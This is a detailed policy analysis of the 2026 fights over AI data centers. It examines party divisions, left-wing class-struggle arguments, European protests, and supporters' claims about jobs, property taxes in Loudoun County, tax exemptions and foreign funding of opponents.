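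The question also offered regulation, not a moratorium, so the 37% is a poor measure of support for the Sanders bill. In August, a Center Square poll asked who should have the most say over approvals. Half of respondents chose local governments, 21% chose the states, and only 11% chose the federal government, according to Styf's *Voters want local governments to have most say on data center projects*.

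Some progressives also defend local power. The AI Now Institute, in a separate proposal called *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power*, asks Congress to keep permits under state and local control and to stop presidents from using emergency powers to override zoning. This fits the institute's call for a national pause only if federal law can block projects but cannot force towns to accept them. Conservatives who believe in local control could reasonably object that towns should also be free to approve projects. Clark and Halsey note that Goochland County, Virginia, adopted zoning to avoid fights over approval.

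Opponents also disagree about energy. Global Strategy Group's June poll for Climate Power found voters receptive to data centers that run on wind and solar power, so some climate advocates favor changing the power supply instead of stopping construction. Michigan, Oregon and Minnesota have passed laws to protect their clean electricity targets as demand grows, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026).

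Trump has urged data centers to build their own power plants, and many developers choose gas. Residents of conservative Tyler, Texas, complained about living in a "gas cloud", while the Democratic leader in Dallas County also objected to the effect on the climate. Moving a gas plant away from homes might satisfy the Tyler residents but not people concerned about the climate. Clean energy would not win over everyone either, since Gallup found that 52% of people who did not worry about the environment opposed a local data center, compared with 78% of those who did.

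### Divisions within each party

Construction unions were the clearest supporters of data centers among the Democrats' traditional allies. Levy reports that their members often answer residents' complaints at council meetings, which technology executives rarely do. National union leaders said membership was growing faster than they had ever seen.

A union can share Sanders's fears about AI but oppose his main remedy. Mike Gage, president of the Nebraska State AFL-CIO, worried about AI replacing workers but still favored data centers because they could create construction jobs and some permanent ones. He pointed to an older data center in Council Bluffs, Iowa, that employs about 60 people.

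Democratic politicians were split too. Progressive candidates used the AI industry as an issue against rivals from the party establishment, according to Semafor's *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC*. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had promoted data centers for their economic benefits, but by August he was promising faster permits and tax breaks only for projects that met certain standards. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reported that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a national moratorium in June.

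Republicans had to choose between the president and many of their voters. On August 31, Trump wrote that communities should reject data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor", and his followers responded with rare frustration, according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said a federal pause could be a "dangerous prospect", and Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana blamed "globalist and communist lobbying" for attacks on data centers. Joe Lonsdale, an investor and Trump donor, called the opponents "BBC radicals", short for Bernie, Bannon and the Chinese Communist Party.

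Other Republicans tried to stay loyal to Trump while offering voters some protection. Brown (2026) reported in *Trump-backed hopeful to succeed DeSantis unveils plan to protect local water, electricity* that Byron Donalds, whom Trump endorsed to succeed DeSantis, had announced a plan to protect local water and electricity. Donalds rejected a yearlong moratorium. Vivek Ramaswamy, the party's nominee for governor of Ohio, went further and called for a moratorium until the state passed new legislation, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026).

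### An alliance or parallel opposition?

Nationally, opponents mostly worked in parallel. Teirstein and Yoder report that more than 800 groups were fighting data centers in 49 states, but they describe separate local fights. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) quotes Michél Legendre of the Dogwood Alliance, which campaigns to protect Southern forests, as saying that many organizations had been "caught kind of flat-footed", leaving communities to organize themselves first.

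The national groups that followed were largely separate. When Food & Water Watch announced its coalition, it named environmental, consumer and progressive groups. HumansFirst was by then conservative. Left and right cooperated more closely in towns such as Murdock, where people from both sides attended the same meetings and asked officials for the same delay.

Despite Bannon's support, the Sanders bill had no Senate co-sponsors in early September, and the House version's 14 supporters were all Democrats. The House did pass a separate bill on electricity costs with large majorities from both parties, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). That bill would require state regulators only to consider making data centers pay for their power.

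Farmers and environmentalists who oppose the same project separately can still influence a county board, which hears from both. Their opposition may not last as long as a coalition's, because they have no shared organization that must settle disagreements over AI, gas or federal power before an election makes those disagreements more important. Megan Mullin, a public policy professor at UCLA, told Teirstein and Yoder that partisanship usually overwhelms issues like this once they attract broad political attention.

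Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch compared the dispute to the early fight over fracking. Many Republicans opposed fracking at first, he said, but the issue became partisan after New York banned it in 2014, and only five states now have bans. The Politico poll partly supports his concern, since opposition to data centers had grown faster among Democrats than Republicans by July. But Republican governors in Florida and Texas had also restricted data centers, which would make it harder for their party to dismiss the whole cause as left-wing.

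## The argument that the dispute is a global class struggle

Some writers on the left described the dispute as part of a worldwide conflict between the people who own AI and the people who work for a living. They thought the farmers, homeowners and environmentalists fighting data centers had more in common than their party affiliations suggested. The sociologist William I. Robinson made this case in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is the Newest Frontier*, an essay that the left-wing news site Truthout published on June 23, 2026.

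### How the argument works

Robinson begins with the claim that a bloc of technology companies, investment firms and the military controls the computing power that businesses, schools and hospitals now depend on. In his view, this dependence gives the bloc power over governments as well as workers.

Robinson argues that the burdens fall on other people. He cites a Friends of the Earth estimate that data centers could add nearly $740 to Irish household utility bills over ten years, or about $6 a month. Such an increase hurts poorer households more because they spend a larger share of their income on electricity. He also cites a United Nations projection that AI will need 9.3 trillion liters of water a year by 2030, enough for 1.3 billion people. That is only about 20 liters per person a day. At the rate Imperial County residents use water, it would supply about 69 million people.

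Robinson expects companies to use AI to replace many workers and make the remaining jobs less skilled and less secure. He therefore calls the resistance "working class struggle from below", even where residents are complaining about noise or water. The essay offers little evidence of how large the job losses will be.

Robinson does not explain why stopping construction would give workers bargaining power. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), published in April by the socialist magazine Jacobin, had made that argument, calling a moratorium "the only leverage we have" to bring AI under democratic control. The reasoning seems to be that AI companies need new buildings to expand, and the public can refuse the permits, power and water those buildings need. If a delay cost the companies enough, they would accept terms on how they use AI.

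Robinson warns that public stakes in AI companies can subsidize them as easily as restrain them. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the public take a 50% stake. According to Robinson, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked to meet Sanders in early June and accepted some public participation, but not a share that large.

### Jacobin's simpler explanation

Jacobin's *Nobody Wants Data Centers in Their Backyard* had given a simpler explanation for the opposition in May. It said people dislike noise, higher bills, tax breaks for rich companies and many uses of AI, while data centers offer their neighbors little benefit. Class plays a smaller part in this explanation, since a wealthy homeowner and a tenant could both object for these reasons.

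Better terms should win over some opponents if people object because they get little in return, but should make little difference if they object to who owns AI. In the October poll, company commitments weakened support for statewide pauses, which fits the first, simpler explanation better.

### Who owns the data centers

Robinson's claim about ownership has good support, at least in Europe. *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, covers five companies that rent out data center space and have at least five projects planned in Europe. It reports that three have their headquarters in the United States and that the American investment firm BlackRock is a leading shareholder in three of the five. It also cites a forecast that the largest technology companies will account for 65% of European data center demand by 2028.

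But the owners are not a completely separate class. Firms such as BlackRock invest largely for other people, including workers with pensions. The fund that invests Canada's public pension contributions plans to buy atNorth, one of Europe's biggest data center operators, with the American company Equinix. A Canadian worker could therefore own a tiny stake in European data centers without knowing it. That worker would have no say in how the company runs them, so this is a better objection to Robinson's claim about ownership than to his claim about control.

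### Disputes outside North America

If the dispute is a global class struggle, conflicts over data centers in other countries should also divide owners from workers. Transcend Media Service's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (2026) describes several of these conflicts. The article also asks foundations to fund such campaigns, which is a reason to emphasize victories.

In 2021 Meta proposed a 200-megawatt data center on 410 acres of farmland outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people. Officials had negotiated with the company for two years while keeping its name out of public records. Residents and farmers objected to the secrecy, the project's size and the loss of scarce renewable power to a foreign company. The town council approved the project that December, but an opposing party then won a council majority and the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta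 needed. Meta abandoned the project in July 2022.

In Ireland, data centers used 23% of the country's electricity last year, up from 5% a decade earlier. Apple abandoned a $1 billion project in Athenry in 2018 after objectors took the case to the Supreme Court. The government responded by letting large applications bypass local councils, which fits Robinson's view that companies have power over governments. But the grid operator, not protesters, caused the main pause in construction. It stopped connecting new data centers around Dublin in 2021 because it feared blackouts, and the pause ended in December 2025.

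The disputes in Chile and Uruguay were mainly about water. Tania Rodríguez, who founded a Chilean water rights group, objected to data centers taking local water "so people in the Global North can draw funny pictures on AI". Many of those people are workers, so her complaint puts workers in rich and poor countries on opposite sides. In Uruguay, Google planned to use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day, about two and a half times the Imperial County request. Google went ahead with the project after making it smaller and agreeing not to cool it with water.

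Opponents in these countries gained leverage by withholding approval, but they used it to stop projects or protect water, and no company gave workers or the public any control over AI in return. Singapore's government also used a pause to set terms. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with conditions that made it more selective about new projects, according to Turki (2026), in *Action Against Data Centers Goes Europe-Wide This Weekend*.

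Leverage also shrinks if companies have alternatives. Black Agenda Report, a left-wing outlet, warns that a developer who loses in one town typically looks for a poorer or less organized one. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) suggests that demand could shift to smaller AI models that people run on their own phones and computers. A moratorium on large data centers would do little to control those models.

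### The income of opponents

Evidence about opponents' incomes is mostly anecdotal. According to The Verge, the mayor of Shelbyville, Indiana, said on camera that he saw "No Data Center" signs only outside run-down houses, most of them rentals. A woman replied that the people living there were working class. Jacobin's April essay counts suburban homeowners in Missouri and conservative farmers in Michigan as part of a "working-class coalition". Many farmers own their land and equipment, and some employ other people, so they don't fit easily into a class defined by working for someone else.

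National polls limit how much opposition can depend on income. Heatmap found 75% of voters opposed in August. Even if everyone in the poorer half of the sample was opposed, so was half of the richer half. This is consistent with Robinson's theory, which sets a small group of owners against nearly everyone else. But a class that broad could be found behind almost any popular cause, so a large majority is weak evidence for the theory.

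Poorer people could still bear more of the harm. The European AI & Society Fund's *Funders’ briefing* says data centers are often in the poorest neighborhoods. To test that claim, researchers would need to compare incomes near the sites with incomes in other places where developers could have built.

### Unions on both sides

Construction unions are a more serious problem for the argument, because many of their members want the work. The head of Long Island's building trades council opposed New York's one-year moratorium. Aracich (2026), in *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums*, argued that the policy ignored safeguards the state already had and put the area at a competitive disadvantage. Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, reported that AI companies and unions formed a group in September to work with governments on data center standards.

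Unions disagree about data centers. In Nevada, some have asked for more projects and others for a moratorium, according to The Nevada Independent's *Some Nevada unions love data centers* (2026). A union of graduate employees at the University of Michigan opposed data centers under the slogan "AI is not inevitable", according to Truthout.

Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) acknowledges that blue-collar and white-collar workers are increasingly on opposite sides. It argues that public anger gives construction unions a chance to demand safety, job protection and a share of the profits. Jacobin's April proposal relied on a different kind of leverage. Construction workers can bargain because companies need their labor. The threat of a moratorium might therefore help them, but an actual one would take away the work they are bargaining over.

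In November the union organizer Stephen Lerner urged American unions to side with the opponents, in Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026). His appeal suggests that many unions had not done so.

Building data centers can create bad jobs. *Electrocutions, Intimidation and Wage Theft Haunt Europe’s Data Center Workers* (McNamara and Daalder, 2026) reports injuries, squalid housing and unpaid wages among migrant workers. A Romanian electrical tester at a Google site in Belgium said he agreed to a last-minute job because people had been fired for refusing. He worked without his protective suit, which was locked away, because fetching it would have taken another 15 minutes and people were waiting. His account supports Robinson's view that owners and workers are in conflict, but the obvious remedy is safer work and enforceable contracts, not a halt to construction.

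### Other views of the conflict

Right-wing opponents also blame elites, but define them differently. Amy Kremer of HumansFirst accused Republican leaders of serving technology billionaires over their own voters, and Chuck Gray of Wyoming attacked Silicon Valley as liberal. Neither complaint is about private ownership, and none of HumansFirst's demands would change it. Unlike Robinson's theory, their view implies that voters can fix the problem by replacing their politicians while keeping capitalism.

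Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) also treats concentrated power as the central issue without dividing people by class. It notes that lawmakers in both parties worry about how much money, information and political influence a few companies hold, a concern that a small business owner could share.

Another view is that the struggle is between countries, not classes. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) says that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have little time to get ahead. If this is right, workers in a democracy have some interest in their own country's companies winning.

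Economists who expect wide gains from AI argue that workers could benefit as consumers even if they own no part of the companies. If AI makes goods and services cheaper to produce, competition can pass the savings on to customers, and displaced workers can move into other jobs. The outcome depends on how much competition there is and how quickly people find comparable work. But 59% of voters in the Milltown Partners poll worried that the gains would go to companies.

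An unnamed economist quoted in Jacobin's May article replied more dismissively that people were mad about data centers and warehouses and would be mad about factories too, if any were left. But in the ITIF poll, more people supported warehouses than opposed them, so people seem to object to data centers in particular and not to every large commercial building.

### The European protest days

International organizing grew after Robinson's essay. Mayors in Europe, Africa, Asia and North America had already signed a pact on data center standards in June, Fortune (2026) reported. On October 10, more than 1,000 people gathered in Milan for what organizers called Italy's first national demonstration against data centers. They demanded a moratorium and a national strategy for the industry, according to *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam* (Corder and Naishadham, 2026).

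On November 6 and 7, a coalition of more than 100 groups held protests across Europe under the name Stop Dirty Data Centres. British campaigners had used the same name for days of action that began in February, according to Global Action Plan. Turki reported that the European Commission was trying at the time to at least triple the EU's data center capacity by about 2032.

The coalition demanded an immediate local, national and European moratorium on large data centers until the public had democratically decided what it needed. Stop Dirty Data Centres' *Days of Action 6-7 Nov 2026* lists nine groups of reasons, including housing, climate, mental health, surveillance and war. One group includes job losses and weaker worker power. The campaign therefore included Robinson's concerns, but class was not its main theme.

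The largest confrontation was in Amsterdam, where protesters entered the construction site of a Microsoft data center. Police detained 150 to 200 people. The organizer, the climate and justice group Geef Tegengas, said the data center would use as much electricity as all the city's households and delay 30,000 new homes. Pro-Palestinian activists joined because Microsoft had sold computing services to the Israeli military, according to *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Microsoft said it respected peaceful protest but did not condone unlawful or unsafe actions.

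Other events were much smaller. Around 100 people protested outside the Polish parliament and about a dozen at a data center on the edge of Berlin. According to *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm* (Turki, 2026), more than 130 attended a conference in Berlin the next day, where people who used blockades and sabotage met others who worked through council meetings. Max Schulze of Leitmotiv, a Dutch digital rights group, questioned whether Europe needed more data centers when those in Germany used only 35% of their capacity.

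European opinion is harder to judge than the protesters' demands. In October 2025, AlgorithmWatch (2025), a digital rights group, reported on a survey of 5,032 people in five countries. A large majority did not want new data centers to slow the energy transition, drain water supplies or raise electricity costs. Few people would want any of those things, so we cannot infer from this result how many would oppose a data center that avoided them.

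### The action planned for January 2027

The next international protest, planned for January 23 and 24, 2027, has broader aims. Its organizers want protests at every existing or planned data center, and by mid-November they counted participants in 19 countries on four continents. Down With Data Centers describes the organizers as activists and tech workers from social movements and unions.

The January organizers' language is closer to Robinson's. They accuse "Big Tech oligarchs" of building data centers to destroy millions of jobs, extend surveillance, automate weapons and spread disinformation. They want to stop the companies' plans for AI, whereas the European coalition demanded a pause until the public could decide. Common Dreams' *Down With Data Centers* (2026), an opinion article published on December 5, calls for action before the companies' tools reach every government building, store,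 classroom and household.

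## What supporters of the construction say and offer

Supporters expect data centers to create jobs, lower local taxes and keep the United States ahead of China, whereas the organizers of the January protests accuse technology companies of building them to destroy jobs. On August 31, 2026, President Trump wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor", and he promised those that accept them "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place". He also called the industry a "Golden Goose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don't build data centers will be 'backwards'*. *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers* (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026) reports that earlier in August he had described both the jobs and the taxes as "enormous".

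The investor Gavin Baker made a more detailed case, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped spread. According to Axios, Baker argued that data centers can pay more in property tax than they save through sales tax exemptions, and that building them creates work for electricians, plumbers and welders. He noted that they account for more than half of the property tax base in Quincy, Washington. He also accepted some of the opponents' demands: he wanted the government to require water-saving cooling in new projects, and he favored special electricity rates that make data centers pay for the power plants they need.

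Gioino (2026) reports in *Trump calls data center opponents 'backwards and poor'* that investment in AI computing infrastructure reached about 1.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the first quarter of 2026, double its share a year earlier. This investment adds less than 1.4% to GDP, because GDP excludes imports and many of the chips come from abroad.

### Jobs during and after construction

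Building a data center takes far more people than running one. A $10 billion campus in Lebanon, Indiana, employs more than 4,000 workers at the height of construction, according to Gioino, but will keep only about 300. That is one permanent job for every $33 million. Research in Virginia found one for every $54 million.

Gioino compares the Virginia figure with an average of 17 jobs per $1 million of investment across the economy. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the Virginia figure includes only permanent jobs, while the average seems to include every job the spending supports.

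Supporters usually cite job totals that include more than permanent jobs at data centers. *How do data centers benefit the state's economy?*, a handout on the Minnesota House's website, attributes 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion of GDP in Virginia to the industry, citing the state's legislative auditor. It also lists $24 billion of data center investment there in one year. At one permanent job per $54 million, that investment would create only about 440 permanent jobs, so much of the 74,000 probably depends on construction continuing.

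The Loudoun Chamber's *Talking Points* attributes 22,883 local jobs in 2021 to the data center industry in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers. Data centers directly employed 4,000 of those people (17%), construction employed 6,686, and the industry "supported" the other 12,197 jobs at other businesses. The chamber represents businesses, and estimates of supported jobs depend heavily on assumptions about where the money goes.

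A county that keeps attracting projects can have construction work for many years. But Heather Madrid, who was collecting signatures for a moratorium in Laramie County, Wyoming, worried that data centers would make it harder for residents to find plumbers and electricians, who were already scarce.

### Loudoun County's tax revenue

The evidence on taxes is much stronger. *Workloads Watts Where They Land* (Rizer, 2025), a presentation by Loudoun County's head of economic development, reports that data centers provided 38% of the county's general fund revenue while occupying less than 3% of its land. The county's property tax rate fell from $1.285 per $100 of assessed value in fiscal 2012 to $0.805 in fiscal 2026. By the fiscal 2027 budget, data centers were paying 45% of all local taxes, according to the Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget* (2026).

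The county also calculates that it receives $26 in tax for every $1 it spends on services for data centers, according to Bacon's Rebellion's *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners*. Homes cost a county more because families send children to its schools. The ratio leaves out drawbacks outside the county's budget, such as noise and higher electricity prices.

Some supporters overstate the case. Independent Women's *Data Centers in Loudoun County, VA Created Significant Tax Reductions for Residents* (2026) gives a plausible total of $875 million in local tax revenue for 2024, but it claims that data centers pay $609 per square foot in property taxes. The county gives $609 as the assessed value per square foot. At a rate of $0.805 per $100 of assessed value, the tax on the building would be about $4.90 per square foot, not counting the separate tax that data centers pay on their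 equipment.

Estimates of what homeowners save also vary. Buddy Rizer, the development director, put the average homeowner's savings at about $3,800 a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Loudoun County's commercial tax base initiative*. The chamber estimated $1,500 to $2,000 when the industry paid less tax. Rizer's figure is what the whole 48-cent cut in the tax rate would save on a home worth about $790,000, so it would be too high if the county could have made part of that cut without data centers.

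Loudoun's tax rate fell by 37%, but an owner whose home rose in value by more than 60% over the same period would still pay more. In 2026 the county left the rate unchanged, and officials expected the average homeowner's bill to rise by about $141 because of higher property values, the Blue Ridge Leader reported. The board cut the vehicle tax to compensate. Without data centers, residents would almost certainly have had to pay more or accept fewer services, but they may not notice the "far lower taxes" mentioned in Trump's post.

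Loudoun officials have also found the revenue hard to predict. They overestimated it one year, when grid problems slowed equipment upgrades, and underestimated it the next. The county considered setting aside more than $70 million to cover such errors, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*.

Much of the uncertainty comes from taxing computers, which lose value quickly, so revenue falls unless companies replace them. In neighboring Prince William County, computer equipment provided $123.9 million of the $293.7 million in data center taxes for 2024, according to the county's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025). The total had grown by 77% in a year, so budgeting for continued growth would be risky. The Loudoun Coalition describes Loudoun County's strategy to keep its dependence on data centers from rising, partly because officials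 expect the building boom there to end.

### What the tax exemptions cost

Counties collect most of this property tax, but states pay for many of the incentives. Virginia exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on computers, generators and cooling systems. To qualify, a project must involve at least $150 million in investment and 50 jobs that pay at least 150% of a local average wage, according to Cville Right Now.

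Dogwood's *Billion-dollar data center tax break preserved in budget deal* (2026) reported that the exemption saved companies $1.6 billion in 2025. That is more than the $1.17 billion that Loudoun and Prince William together collected from data centers in 2024. Fortune put the cost of Georgia's exemption at $2.6 billion a year and reported that Texas had raised its own cost estimate from $150 million to more than $1 billion.

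Without the exemption, some companies would have built elsewhere, so Virginia would not have collected the full $1.6 billion. Rizer says in SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia* that the exemption was a large part of why the industry invested more than $200 billion in the state. The policy's value therefore depends on how many data centers would have come without it.

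A rough estimate from the two counties' figures is that Virginia's sales tax exemption would break even if 42% of the data centers would have come without it. The state would have given up about $0.68 billion in sales tax on those data centers, and the other 58% would account for the same amount in local tax. If fewer would have come anyway, the exemption would bring in more tax than it gave up. The estimate combines figures from two different years and leaves out other counties, income taxes and the cost of public services, so the actual break-even point could be quite different.

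Even if Virginia gains overall, a household in a county without data centers shares the cost of the exemption but gets none of Loudoun's property tax. In June 2026 Virginia lawmakers kept the exemption, which runs until 2035, and added a tax on the energy data centers use.

### Highways and competition with China

When the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation released its August poll, its president, Daniel Castro, said, "Data centers are to AI what highways were to the automobile." He argued that blocking them might preserve some land but would leave the country with less investment and less ability to compete. His argument is strongest as a warning about every town refusing, because decisions that may be reasonable for each town could together leave everyone without something most people use.

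The comparison also helps explain why data centers are less popular than roads. People who live near a highway can drive on it, but a chatbot works just as well for someone a thousand miles from the data center. In ITIF's poll, 48% supported a new road or highway in their community and 18% opposed it. Asked about nearby land with no other viable use, 49% of respondents preferred to leave it empty and 33% preferred a data center. Accepting that a country needs highways also doesn't settle where they should go. Residents of several American cities stopped highways through their neighborhoods in the 1960s and 1970s.

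Supporters often present the choice as one between American and Chinese dominance. Trump wrote that China "could not be happier" about the opposition. Michael Lucci of State Armor, a group concerned with Chinese influence, told The Center Square that whichever country dominates AI will probably dominate the century's leading technologies.

Trump also wrote in his post that "plenty of other places" wanted data centers. If so, a town that refuses one gives up the money but does the country little harm, because the company can build elsewhere. The argument about China is therefore stronger against a national moratorium, or against refusals so widespread that companies run out of good sites.

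Voters have not found the national security argument very persuasive. In Noble Predictive Insights' June poll for The Center Square, 54% thought more data centers were not worth the strain on electricity, water and infrastructure, while 29% considered them important for national security and competition with China. Even Trump voters leaned slightly against them, 44% to 41%.

### The scapegoat argument

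Some supporters say data centers are blamed for problems they did not cause. Energy Secretary Chris Wright denied that Americans were paying higher prices because of them, Fortune reported in February. In *Data Centers Make Easy Targets For Rising Energy Bills*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2026) calls data centers "poor scapegoats". According to Axios' *Data center industry ramps up pushback on cost claims* (2026), the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, promoted a review in May that warned against blaming higher bills on a single cause. The coalition had commissioned the review from the consulting firm E3.

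The warning against blaming a single cause is sound, since electricity prices were rising before the AI boom, but Wright's denial goes too far. By the time he spoke, forecast demand from data centers had already raised capacity charges for customers in the PJM region.

### The $39 million in foreign grants

Other supporters question whether the opposition is genuine. In April 2026 the American Energy Institute, a Texas nonprofit unrelated to the American Enterprise Institute, reported that 12 organizations opposing data centers had received more than $39 million from foreign donors. Its chief executive, Jason Isaac, told The Center Square that the opposition was "not organic or purely local". Interior Secretary Doug Burgum made a similar claim in May.

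The Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show* lists the grants. The totals below are sums of its figures, some of which are rounded.

| Donor | Total | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Foundation | $18.4 million | 350.org, GAIA, Oil Change International, New York Communities for Change |
| Hansjörg Wyss | $14.0 million | Indivisible Project, Americans for Financial Reform, Sierra Club, Greenpeace USA |
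| KR Foundation | about $3.5 million | Oil Change International, 350.org, Friends of the Earth |
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | about $3.2 million | John Muir Project, 350.org |
| Chris Hohn | $0.2 million | Extinction Rebellion |

These groups signed the December 2025 letter asking Congress for a national moratorium. The $39 million counts grants to them from these donors for any purpose. GAIA, for example, campaigns against waste incinerators. A grant for one purpose can free up money for another, so foreign donations may have helped some of the groups campaign against data centers. But the total does not measure how much anyone spent on campaigning against them.

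The count also provides no evidence of the Chinese funding that several politicians have suggested. The donors are European foundations and billionaires. The 12 organizations are a small fraction of the more than 800 groups fighting data centers across the country.

A spokeswoman for the Wyss Foundation told the Free Beacon that it "was not involved" in the letter and that its grants were "unrelated". The other donors and the groups did not respond to the outlet. Madrid, the Wyoming petitioner, said foreign funding probably existed somewhere but called the idea that it drove her campaign "ridiculous". *Some Claim Foreign 'Dark Money' Is Funding Anti-Data Center Sentiment Across U.S* (Jean, 2026) quotes her as adding, "We're being treated like we're stupid."

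Betsey Hale, who runs the economic development group Cheyenne LEADS, had more specific reasons to be suspicious. She could not find the "Citizens of Wyoming" that a newspaper ad listed as its sponsor, and she said some online critics had turned out not to exist. Fake accounts would be a reason to distrust some online comments, but would not show who had created the accounts. Cale Case, a Republican state senator, thought Hale's group was trying to "deflect some heat".

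DeSmog's *American Energy Institute (AEI)* reports that the institute's sister trade association consists mainly of fossil fuel companies, which can profit from selling gas to power data centers. DeSmog, a critic of that industry, found $875,000 in grants to the institute in 2023 and 2024, including $725,000 from DonorsTrust, a fund that lets donors stay anonymous.

Another advocacy group, Power the Future, made similar claims about environmental groups' funding. Fox News noted that it was unclear whether donors had given the money to oppose data centers. Leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee nevertheless cited Power the Future's research when they asked the FBI for a briefing on foreign influence, according to Grant County Beat's *PTF report spurs congressional calls for FBI investigation into foreign donors*.

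### Company advertising

In November and December 2025, Meta spent $6.4 million on television ads promoting data centers, according to the Bangkok Post's *Meta Ad Campaign Aims to Sway Public Opinion of Data Centres*. One ad showed a diner, a farm and a high school football field in Altoona, Iowa, while a narrator described what a data center had done for the local economy.

Meta ran the ads in Washington and eight state capitals, which suggests it wanted to reach lawmakers as well as the public. The New York Times' *Meta Campaigns to Change Opinions on Data Centers* (2026) reported that Diane Papan, a California legislator, feared towns would commit to the industry and ask ten years later, "What have we done to ourselves?"

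By late August 2026, Build American AI, an advocacy group linked to a pro-AI super PAC, was ready to spend $50 million defending data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. That was more than all the foreign grants in the American Energy Institute's count.

Opposition rose sharply in the months after Meta's ads, though it might have risen even faster without them. Fortune reported in January that the Data Center Coalition was also urging developers to talk to residents earlier and support community projects.

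### What payment would win support

In its June survey, the University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked the 2,642 respondents who did not support a local data center to imagine that a technology company was negotiating a one-time tax rebate for every resident. It asked how large the rebate would have to be for them to say they supported the project. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% said they would need more than $1 million.

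The institute calculates that paying $10,000 to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is 2.4% of the cost of the Lebanon campus. If people did as they said, the payment would win over about half of the non-supporters and raise total support from less than 20% to nearly 60%.

The price rose with income, from a median of $10,000 for households earning less than $75,000 to $25,000 for those earning up to $150,000 and $50,000 for those earning more. This may not mean that richer people object more strongly, since the same payment matters less to them. A company that relied on payments would still find it cheapest to build near poorer people.

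Nobody received any money, so the answers may not predict what people would do. Some may have named a high price as they would in a negotiation, while others might reject a real offer as a bribe. Loudoun's experience suggests the form of payment matters. If Rizer's estimate is right, the average homeowner there saves $10,000 in less than three years, but the saving comes as a tax bill that is lower than it would otherwise be and may still be rising.

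The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a later study that tested which kinds of community investment the public would prefer. The institute randomly assigned people to one of four conditions and asked for their views before and after. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so researchers can attribute differences in how much their opinions change to what each group read. The study measured opinions in a survey, so it does not show how people would act at a council meeting.

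The institute has a stake in the subject. It opened with a $20 million government contract for national security work, according to the University of Virginia's *Senator, Intelligence Chief Join UVA Leaders To Open National Security Institute*. Its monitor is based on the premise that American security will depend on data centers.

### Which messages change minds

The Rainey Center, a think tank that has published a brief on the benefits of data centers, tested arguments on 1,010 registered voters in May. After reading that modern data centers recycle water, 37% said they became more supportive and 6% said they became less supportive, which the center describes as a net shift of 31 points.

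Most respondents reported no change or were unsure, and someone who moved from strong to mild opposition would count as "more supportive", so the result is not a 31-point rise in support. Respondents also judged their own change of mind, which is less reliable than comparing their answers with those of people who had not read the message.

The center also tested eight arguments for construction:

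| Argument | Net effect in points |
|---|---|
| Critics spread lies, and new data centers bring their own power and recycle water | +37 |
| Data centers' taxes lower property taxes for people nearby | +36 |
| Construction creates blue-collar jobs that don't need a degree | +35 |
| Without data centers, China will win the AI race | +30 |
| Without data centers here, China will hold Americans' photos and passwords | +24 |

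The other three, about lower prices, economic growth and everyday online services, scored between +26 and +33. The most effective argument was also misleading, because most developers prefer to buy power from the local utility. A company that used this message could lose trust once residents saw its plans.

The two arguments about China did worse than those about taxes and jobs. When the center asked voters to choose, 48% put local concerns about electricity and water first, even if that meant more data centers overseas, and 28% wanted to make it easier to build them in the United States. Republicans split evenly, at 39% each.

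Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, found a larger effect from changing the project itself. In its April poll by Global Strategy Group, voters opposed a local data center by 9 points but supported one powered by clean energy instead of fossil fuels by 31. They opposed one with gas or diesel generators beside it by 18. The Rainey Center, which has different aims, found that solar power with batteries was the most popular energy source for a nearby data center. This agreement makes the preference more believable, though neither poll asked people to accept a real project or pay for its power.

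Residents would also have to believe the offer. In the Climate Power poll, voters who distrusted AI companies to look out for them on data centers outnumbered those who trusted them by 27 points. Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a technology trade group, acknowledged that the industry had not yet worked out how to convince people it would keep its promises, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds*. In the Rainey Center's survey, 66% of voters wanted operators to sign a community benefits agreement before construction began, with commitments on local hiring, infrastructure and payments to the community.

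## Whether people are objecting to the buildings or to AI

Some opponents object to what a data center does to the area around it, while others object to AI itself. A woman who lives 130 meters from a proposed site in Olds, Alberta, said she was "not necessarily anti-AI". In Vancouver, Telus promised renewable power and low water use, but protesters still accused AI developers of stealing artists' work. Supporters who offered residents lower taxes, recycled water or a rebate were assuming that people object to the local effects. A developer could win over the neighbor in Olds with a better project in a better place, but perhaps not someone who objects to AI.

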